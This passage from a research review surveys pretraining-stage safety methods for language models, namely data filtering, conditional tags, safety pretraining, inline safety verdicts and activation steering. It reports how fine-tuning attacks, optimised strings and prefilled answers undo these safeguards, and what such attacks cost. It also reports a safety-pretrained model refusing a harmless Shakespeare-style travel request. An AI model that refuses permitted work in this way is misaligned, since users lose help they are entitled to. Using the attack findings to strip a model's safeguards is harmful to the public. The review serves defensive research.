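O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models protected only by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards.

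Filtering also remained effective after ordinary fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models did no better than before on hazardous biology, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

The attack was large compared with earlier ones but small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, a slightly newer version of the H100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this to be the total for four runs. They estimate that one full run needs about 10 GPU-hours and costs $50. The usual rule for training costs gives a similar answer:

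6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is a little over six hours on one H100 at the team's pretraining speed, or less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps already has the hardware and skill to run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be the harder part, since even WMDP was expensive to develop and truly dangerous information should be harder to collect. But their own attack used published papers, which a determined attacker could also find, though their point may hold for secret or unwritten knowledge.

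### Why do other studies find less resistance?

Rathi and Radford compared how hard it is to undo filtering and the unlearning method RMU. They fine-tuned models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took 3 times as many. Undoing document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many.

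Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. These are the results for their largest models:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
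| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

So training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to undo document filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did on average. A model can probably achieve much of that by learning the style and common vocabulary of medical papers. The WMDP questions test particular facts, which a model is less likely to find in a small sample of text. The unfiltered model in the newer study had also trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so it was a low standard to match.

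An attacker would care more about specific facts than about average loss, so O'Brien and colleagues' measure is closer to the real concern. But the newer results are a good reason not to treat 300 million tokens as a general estimate of how long the effects of filtering last.

The last row of the table describes a new method. While training a model on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Reversing training in this way often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training continued throughout and kept general performance almost unchanged. The model was somewhat worse at biology than a model trained with filtering alone.

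Suppression gave about 3 times as much resistance as filtering did for the smallest models and 20 times as much for the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 can do in under a minute.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining filtering with teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information and mixed the results into the midtraining data. This slightly slowed the attack on one test, but often raised the model's score on others. They suspect that the false papers still made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess answers.

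### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

The models that cause most concern are much larger than any in these experiments, so it matters how durability changes with size. Maiwald and colleagues studied this in protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

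Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, using about 315 billion tokens for each model. They scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering therefore had a larger effect on larger models while remaining quite selective, as Rathi and Radford had found with text.

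Restoring the lost performance also took more computing in larger models. The table shows how much fine-tuning on viral proteins it took for a filtered model to predict such proteins as well as an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ |

This would cost only $47 to $79, even for the largest model. The larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning but needed more tokens overall because they had a larger gap to close.

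Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, with larger models needing less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. The studies may disagree because Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining data for every model size, while Rathi and Radford used more for larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more data, and their results for document filtering agree with Rathi and Radford's. Their largest model had nine times as many parameters as their smallest and was trained on about nine times as much text, but an attacker needed slightly fewer tokens to undo its filtering (0.10 million, compared with 0.13 million for the smallest). The attack on the largest model took more computing only because a larger model needs more computing to process each token.

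Recovery in the largest protein model took at most about 0.4% of the computing used to pretrain it. If that share held for a frontier model that cost $100 million to train, recovery would cost roughly $400,000, enough to deter casual misuse but not a well-funded group. The cost could be far lower, because the language-model results suggest that the share falls as models grow.

### What can a filtered model still do?

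A model trained on filtered data can still use harmful information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazardous papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer.

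Developers can combine the two methods, since each compensates for a weakness of the other. The combination also gave better protection against prompts with example questions. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed, including the combination.

One argument is that a model adds little when the dangerous text is easy to find, because an attacker could read it directly. This is more convincing when the attacker is an expert than a novice, who may need the model to explain the text or connect it with other sources. If a company keeps its weights private, it can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use text supplied to it. The company could train one filtered model and let only approved researchers connect it to a database of sensitive papers.

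A filter also protects only against the subjects its developers thought to include. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups and stayed about the same on others. Filters also miss some material on the subjects they do cover: O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in tests. Their keywords and pretraining data were mainly English, and a developer training on many languages would need a filter that works in all of them. Bengio and colleagues list filtering errors, high costs and damage to data quality among the main difficulties with very large datasets.

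Filtering most harms useful knowledge close to the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

None of these studies tested whether filtering would stop someone from making a weapon. They used medicine and biology exam questions as proxies, partly because small models can learn something about them. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size trained on far more text. It was also a base model that could not search the web or carry out a long task. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general science that a filter leaves in, but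 these experiments can't show how often.

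## Can good behaviour be taught during pretraining?

Pretraining can teach a small model to write less abuse and to keep refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. The best results also depend on post-training that matches the pretraining, or on a special decoding method. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can still remove most of the protection.

### Labelling good and bad text

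A filter discards everything a model could have learned from a harmful document. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the documents and tried to teach the model which parts not to imitate. Their most successful method was conditional training, in which a program scores every sentence in the pretraining data and puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. A web page with two sentences might become:

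(good) The bus was late again. (bad) The driver is a useless idiot.

The model then learns to predict the whole text, including the tags. Training maximises this quantity:

objective = log P(tag 1, sentence 1, tag 2, sentence 2, …)

The model learns grammar and facts from both sentences, and it also learns that insults tend to follow the bad tag. To get harmless text, the developer starts the model's output with the good tag and prevents the model from generating the bad one.

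Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains the method with Bayes' rule:

P(text, given the good tag) ∝ P(text) × P(good tag, given the text)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a sentence is equally likely to start with "Thanks" or "You", and 90% of those starting with "Thanks" are good, compared with 40% of those starting with "You". The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so after a good tag the model should start with "Thanks" 69% of the time. It still writes like its training data, but favours the parts that the scoring program rates as good.

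Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods:

- Filtering removes the documents with the worst average scores and repeats some of the others to make up the difference.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally but lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, by maximising log(1 − P(token)).
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's effect on training by e^(score ÷ β), so the model learns less from worse sentences.
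- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the score that the model predicted.

The formulas may explain why some of these methods did badly. Unlikelihood training would penalise "the" and "is" as well as "idiot" in the sentence about the driver. Reward-weighted regression reduced the weight of toxic text too little. In the toxicity experiment, scores ran from 0 for harmless text to −1 for text that was certainly toxic, and β was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37.

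The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They used Detoxify, a small classifier, to score toxicity, and had each finished model write 4,096 passages without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. As with targeted negative training, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the scores may overstate how well the method works.

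Conditional training did little damage to general ability. After further training on eight tests of language understanding, the conditionally trained model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining and 71.0 for filtering. Unlikelihood training averaged 68.8 and reward-weighted regression 58.2. But in a separate experiment on Python code, filtering preserved programming ability better than conditional training did.

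Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts to elicit toxic replies from the models, using the most successful ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the most effective prompt drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. Scores for every method were still rising when the experiment ended, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

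### Is this better than fine-tuning?

To find out whether early training matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their pretraining. They used the scores only for the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 300 million tokens. Using them throughout pretraining gave better results on toxicity, personal data and code style. The table shows how much personal data the models wrote, such as names and email addresses:

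| When training used the scores | Items of personal data per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 1.3 |
| Last 50% of tokens | 1.8 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 2.3 |

The paper lists "3.3B tokens" beside the last result, but this must be an error, since 3.3 billion tokens is the length of the whole training run. The description of the experiment gives 300 million. The paper also describes early training as "two to three times more effective" than this short fine-tuning, but the scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

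Early training made a larger difference under attack. The model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the personal-data score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of training earlier from that of training more, because the fine-tuned models learned from fewer scored sentences. Adding two unfamiliar tags to an existing model also disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the short fine-tuning run. But that run still used 10% of all training tokens, far more than developers normally used for fine-tuning at the time, so a typical run might have done even worse.

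Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning but left it out of the comparison because it did not perform as well as supervised fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that early training has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning in very small models, but not how it compares with the post-training that companies use.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and 600 billion tokens of pretraining data. They first scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score. Finding a reliable classifier took some work, as one candidate gave a harmless article about robotic sunglasses a 4 on the grounds of self-harm and radiation exposure.

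They then made three kinds of synthetic text from the harmful documents:

- For documents that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the content with an explanation of what was wrong or dangerous. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why.
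- Llama then turned these dialogues into moral education, in the form of articles like those on an educational website.

The rewriting alone produced more than 100 billion tokens. Generating that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of the number needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues released the data.

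They also inserted a harmfulness tag into unsafe text, at random positions making up 5% of its length. Safe text never contained the tag. The model learns to expect the tag near harmful material, although the tag, unlike those in conditional training, doesn't mark where a bad sentence begins.

Before post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After post-training that included examples of refusals, all the models looked safe, with attack success rates near zero.

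The differences reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. The table shows attack success rates after this harmless training, along with the average score on nine tests of general ability where the paper reports one:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
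| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The above plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The above plus harmfulness tags | about 8% | – |

Training only on the safest text made the result worse, perhaps because the model was trained on too little harmful text to recognise it. The three kinds of synthetic text roughly halved the attack success rate without a clear loss of general ability.

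Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusal dialogues and 10.2 for rewritten text, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain. The order of the additions may have affected these figures, since each had less harm left to prevent than the one before. The experiment also can't show what moral education would achieve without the other two.

### How much of the gain comes from decoding?

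The harmfulness tag is most useful with SafeBeam, a decoding method that Maini and colleagues designed for it. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam also calculates the probability that the next token after each candidate is the harmfulness tag. It discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

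Suppose the tag's probability after each of four candidates is 0.01, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.40, respectively. SafeBeam drops the last two, even if they are the most fluent. Because it compares candidates with one another, it works only if at least one of them is safe.

The models in the first five rows of the table had never seen the tag, so SafeBeam could not have helped them, and the fall from 38.8% to 20.0% must come from the training data. The cause of the further fall to 8.4% is less certain. Maini and colleagues give 8.4% as their final result and describe using the tag to steer the model as it generates text, so this figure very probably depends on SafeBeam. If so, tags and decoding together account for 11.6 points of the total reduction of 30.4, or a little over a third.

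SafeBeam can only work well if the model has learned what the tag means. When Maini and colleagues used ordinary pretraining and added the tag only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adding tags during pretraining, because the model that got them only in fine-tuning also seems to have been trained without the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education, which had lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags.

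Sam and colleagues trained models on the same kinds of data and tested them with both ordinary decoding and SafeBeam. A simple classifier could distinguish safe from harmful text more accurately when it used the internal activity of models trained with tags. The tags therefore seem to sharpen the model's internal distinction between safe and harmful text, which SafeBeam uses to choose between answers. Anyone with the weights can choose not to use SafeBeam.

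### What did other researchers find?

O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking protected the models better than filtering did.

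This fits the poor result for training on only the safest text. It is weaker evidence against the full method, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their model only as filtered and don't mention harmfulness tags or SafeBeam.

Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues released. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to more than 75% of test requests. With the SafeBeam decoding method, the figure was still above 60%. The protection that had survived mathematics training mostly failed against this deliberate attack.

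SafeLM also refused some harmless requests, such as one for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, which it said would be culturally inappropriate. It gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for Li and colleagues' baseline model. But the two models had different post-training, which may explain the extra refusals. Maini and colleagues compared models with similar post-training and found that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal.

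### Teaching a model to check its own text

In June 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a method that inserts safety verdicts at regular intervals in the pretraining data. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A classifier with 600 million parameters adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage, and unsafe verdicts include the type of harm. An end-of-document token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses examples in the same format.

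The model then produces these labels as it writes. In one test, the researchers asked it how to break into a car and supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. The model continued for part of a sentence, labelled the text as describing an illegal act, and stopped. Unlike SafeBeam, this method works with ordinary decoding.

Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tried adding the verdicts at different stages. All the models also had ordinary safety training. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack:

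| Stages with safety verdicts | Optimised string added to the request (AdvBench) | Start of a harmful answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts only in pretraining gave no protection against these attacks, probably because post-training in a different format taught the model to stop producing verdicts. Adding them only in post-training achieved most of the reduction, and adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining rate by more than half.

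Part of the benefit came from better recognition of harmful text. The model that learned verdicts in both pretraining and post-training identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model that learned them only in post-training. It also wrongly labelled a few more safe responses as unsafe. Its average score on six tests of general knowledge and understanding was 46.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 47.6%.

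The method may also help prevent harmful answers that a model infers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues tested this using invented drugs and their effects. A model could learn that a drug causes heart failure, which is a useful warning, and then reverse the fact to answer someone who asks how to cause heart failure.

Removing the explicitly harmful statements from pretraining didn't prevent this. After harmless fine-tuning, the filtered model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions, and a model trained on rewritten statements answered 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%. Combining filtering with safety verdicts reduced harmful answers to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. The models had only 135 million parameters and the harmful answers were simple reversals, so the experiment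 shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is in real models.

Li and colleagues also tested how well the 1.7-billion-parameter models resist fine-tuning. They assumed that a company controls the process, mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data, and starts every answer with the marker that introduces a verdict. The model complied with none of the harmful test requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A model that learned verdicts only in post-training also kept them after the mathematics training, but quickly lost them during prolonged training on harmful examples.

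Without the company's two precautions, compliance rose to 20.8% after mathematics training and to 79.5% after training on harmful examples. The method therefore does little to protect an open-weight model against deliberate fine-tuning.

The advantage of starting in pretraining might also shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and at every size, those that learned verdicts in both stages were the safest. But the models that learned verdicts only in post-training improved rapidly with size at recognising harmful text. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need the verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, which would save much of the work of labelling the data.

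## Does a model have to see harmful text in order to avoid producing it?

A model doesn't need to see dangerous knowledge to avoid giving it out, because it can't state what it never learned. Toxic language may be different. In one set of small models, adding abusive text to the pretraining data made the models more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards. The contrast may reflect a general difference between knowledge and behaviour, but the experiments on dangerous knowledge and those on toxic language also differ in several other ways.

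### The argument from exposure

Jeff Wu made an early version of the argument in a blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Wu compares training a model to raising a child, and says that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach it about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter it. A model would likewise learn about racism in pretraining and how to respond to it in fine-tuning. Without this training, a model that has never read a racist essay might still write one on request, by combining what it knows about essays with the thesis in the prompt. Wu expected filtering to work less well as models got better at generalising in this way, and fine-tuning to work better because models would need fewer examples to infer the intended values.

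Later papers made the argument more specific. In outline, it runs as follows:

- A model has to recognise toxic text to avoid it, since otherwise it can't tell which continuations to avoid.
- It learns to recognise toxic text from examples, because a remark can be insulting without containing a single rude word.
- With more examples, it represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a developer can suppress toxicity without disturbing much else.

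The examples don't all have to come from pretraining. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that the tuned versions consistently detect toxicity better. But the base models had probably been trained on plenty of toxic web pages, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning could teach a model to recognize toxicity if it had seen none in pretraining.

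Indirect evidence suggests that frequent examples produce clearer representations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as the capital of France. The more often two terms appeared together in the pretraining text, the better a simple linear rule described how the model connected them. This result is a correlation, and the study looked at facts rather than tone.

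### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on data selected in different ways. For some, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a chosen level of toxicity. Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The models that identified toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

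Filtering also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered the average score on question answering by 2.7%. Removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised that score by 1.7%.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores might simply come from having less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because filtering out low-quality text also removed data, yet improved most scores. But the toxic documents were longer and rated higher in quality than the rest, perhaps because many of them were books, so a toxicity filter also removed a lot of good prose.

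*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested how removing training data affects very small models. Removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the total, significantly reduced social bias without any later training, but slightly reduced performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance just as much but reduced bias less. In these models, the drop in performance came from losing text of any kind.

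### Adding text from a toxic forum

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text, so a loss of clean text can't explain their results. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of Olmo on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

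The added forum text had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, the MMLU score was 31.2% with no forum text and 32.8% with 20% forum text. Guessing scores 25%, so these models scored too close to chance for the results to show much about larger models.

To measure how well the models recognized toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head, a part of the model that carries information from one position in the text to another. Each classifier had to separate toxic from harmless statements in a dataset called ToxiGen. On average, the classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for the model trained on 25% forum text than for the model trained on none. The difference is small, but the model trained on forum text also had more heads with high accuracy, which are the most useful ones for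 activation steering.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. A researcher records the activity on toxic and harmless text, finds the direction that separates them, and shifts the activity towards the harmless side at every token:

new activity = original activity + strength × harmless direction

Steering can have side effects because a model represents more concepts than its activity has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this overlap as follows:

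entanglement of a concept = its highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any other concept

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Moving the activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from slang. If the similarity were 0.1, it would move only 1 unit away from slang.

The researchers tested how entanglement depends on training data with a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the data were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should be easier to steer away from toxicity with less effect on its other behavior.

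Li, Chen and colleagues next tested the real models. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table compares models trained with no forum text and with 10% forum text. It lists toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. It also lists the loss on ordinary web text.

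| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
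| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on forum text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was the less toxic of the two after every treatment. The benefit of training on forum text was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO, so it isn't limited to steering.

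The strong-steering results look better than they are, because strong steering also did considerable damage to the forum-trained model's ordinary writing, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of this model and strong steering of the clean one, since their losses are nearly equal (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the forum-trained model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers had also used ToxiGen to train their classifiers, which may have made steering look better on that test.

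When forum text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment, and they consider 25% far too high for practical use.

They also attacked the models with optimised strings added to 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the forum-trained one. That difference of 15 requests could well be chance. A model that writes badly may also fail to give a useful harmful answer.

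Anyone who has the weights can turn steering off and get back the more toxic model. Adding toxic text therefore makes more sense for a company that keeps its weights private.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark in which steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. They instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read a description of the coming passage through a separate channel that the text can't alter. This gave stronger control than prompting or steering did in similar open models and held up better against hostile prompts. A developer might therefore get precise control of a concept by labelling the pretraining data, without adding more toxic text.

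Newer forms of steering also do less damage. *GAPS* (2026) covers several that intervene only when the text so far seems toxic. For the same reduction in toxicity, they raised perplexity less than constant steering did. If a model trained without toxic data can be steered with this little damage, there is less reason to add such data.

### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

If models need to see what they should avoid, a model trained on almost no medical text should be bad at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this on their filtered models and found that whether it was true depended on the filter.

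The first test was whether the filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on the unfiltered model's activity, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They then took their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models and fine-tuned them to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual. On new questions, the models behaved very differently:

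- With token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- With loss masking, it refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- With document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The over-refusal was partly due to the format of the refusals. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the model with document filtering refused fewer ordinary requests, though token removal still gave the best results.

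Their explanation is that the model trained with token removal only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder, because a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in an insult, just not used that way. The other results fit this explanation reasonably well, since loss masking leaves the medical words visible and document filtering leaves many of them in documents mostly about something else.

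The same explanation predicts a weakness, which appeared in experiments on models with 61 million parameters. Models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. If the filter had removed both, a developer would therefore have trouble getting the model to discuss headaches but not viruses.

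The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse from a small number of questions in post-training, without having read the answers in pretraining. It doesn't show that a model can learn to refuse without any examples, since the refusal training contained medical questions.

### Does the difference lie between capability and propensity?

To reconcile the findings, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exposure to harmful text helps with propensities such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge, but not with scientific facts, which a model learns from a small part of its data.

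This explanation fits both the success of filtering out hazardous biology text and the poor result that Maini and colleagues got from training only on the safest text. Tice and colleagues also consider their results on text about AI consistent with the case for keeping negative examples.

But refusing is a propensity too, and Rathi and Radford's models learned it better after token removal. Filtering also reduced toxic writing in Longpre and colleagues' models and bias in the BabyLM models. So exposure can't be necessary for every improvement in behaviour. It may matter mainly when a model has to make fine distinctions between uses of familiar words. Rathi and Radford guess that their results would extend to traits such as toxicity, while O'Brien and colleagues expect nearly the opposite.

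The existing experiments can't settle this because they changed the kind of harm, the treatment of the data and the post-training all at once. A better experiment would apply the same filters and the same refusal training to four targets:

| | Distinctive vocabulary | Ordinary vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Medicine | Confidence tricks |
| Behaviour | Using slurs | Sneering at people |

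For each target, researchers would compare no filtering, document filtering and token removal by measuring recognition, correct refusals and over-refusal. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should help with medicine and confidence tricks but make slurs and sneering harder to control. If the effect depends instead on how familiar the words are, token removal should help with medicine and slurs but not with confidence tricks or sneering.

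This would be fairly cheap with models of the size that Li, Chen and colleagues used. Each of their training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100s, or under 192 GPU-hours. Training two models on each of nine datasets, one unfiltered and eight filtered, would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. That would cost about $7,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of labelling the data.

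## How early in training must the work begin?

Work on a model's behaviour can often wait until the end of pretraining. In the most direct comparison, documents about well-behaved AI helped nearly as much when used only in the last 0.2% of a base model's training as when used throughout. Durably removing knowledge takes more computation. One promising method distils an unlearned model into a damaged copy of itself, but at full strength it uses more than half the computation needed to train a new model.

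### How much training does each method repeat?

Fine-tuning a finished model and training a new one are the two ends of a range. A developer who saved copies of a model during pretraining can go back to one of them, change the data and repeat only the pretraining that came after it.

The table shows where the main options fall on this range, using figures from Tice and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025).

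| What the developer does | Training needed, as a share of the base model's |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on a billion tokens | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.7% |
| New midtraining | 9% |
| New data for the last 40% of pretraining | 40% |
| Distilling an unlearned model into a heavily damaged copy | 60–80% |
| New data for the last 80% of pretraining | 80% |
| Training from scratch | 100% |

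Continued pretraining takes more work than its place in the table suggests, because the developer usually has to repeat post-training afterward. Going back to an earlier stage also requires a saved copy of the model from that stage and the original training data, which people who download an open-weight model often don't get.

### What if safety data starts partway through pretraining?

Sam and colleagues varied when a model first received the safety data that Maini and colleagues had developed. One model received it from the start of pretraining. Two others trained only on text rated safe for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then began receiving the safety data. A fourth, which the paper labels "100%", trained only on the filtered safe text and never received any safety data.

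The best starting point depended on whether the model used ordinary sampling, which here picked each token from the ten most probable, or SafeBeam, which relies on the harmfulness tag.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
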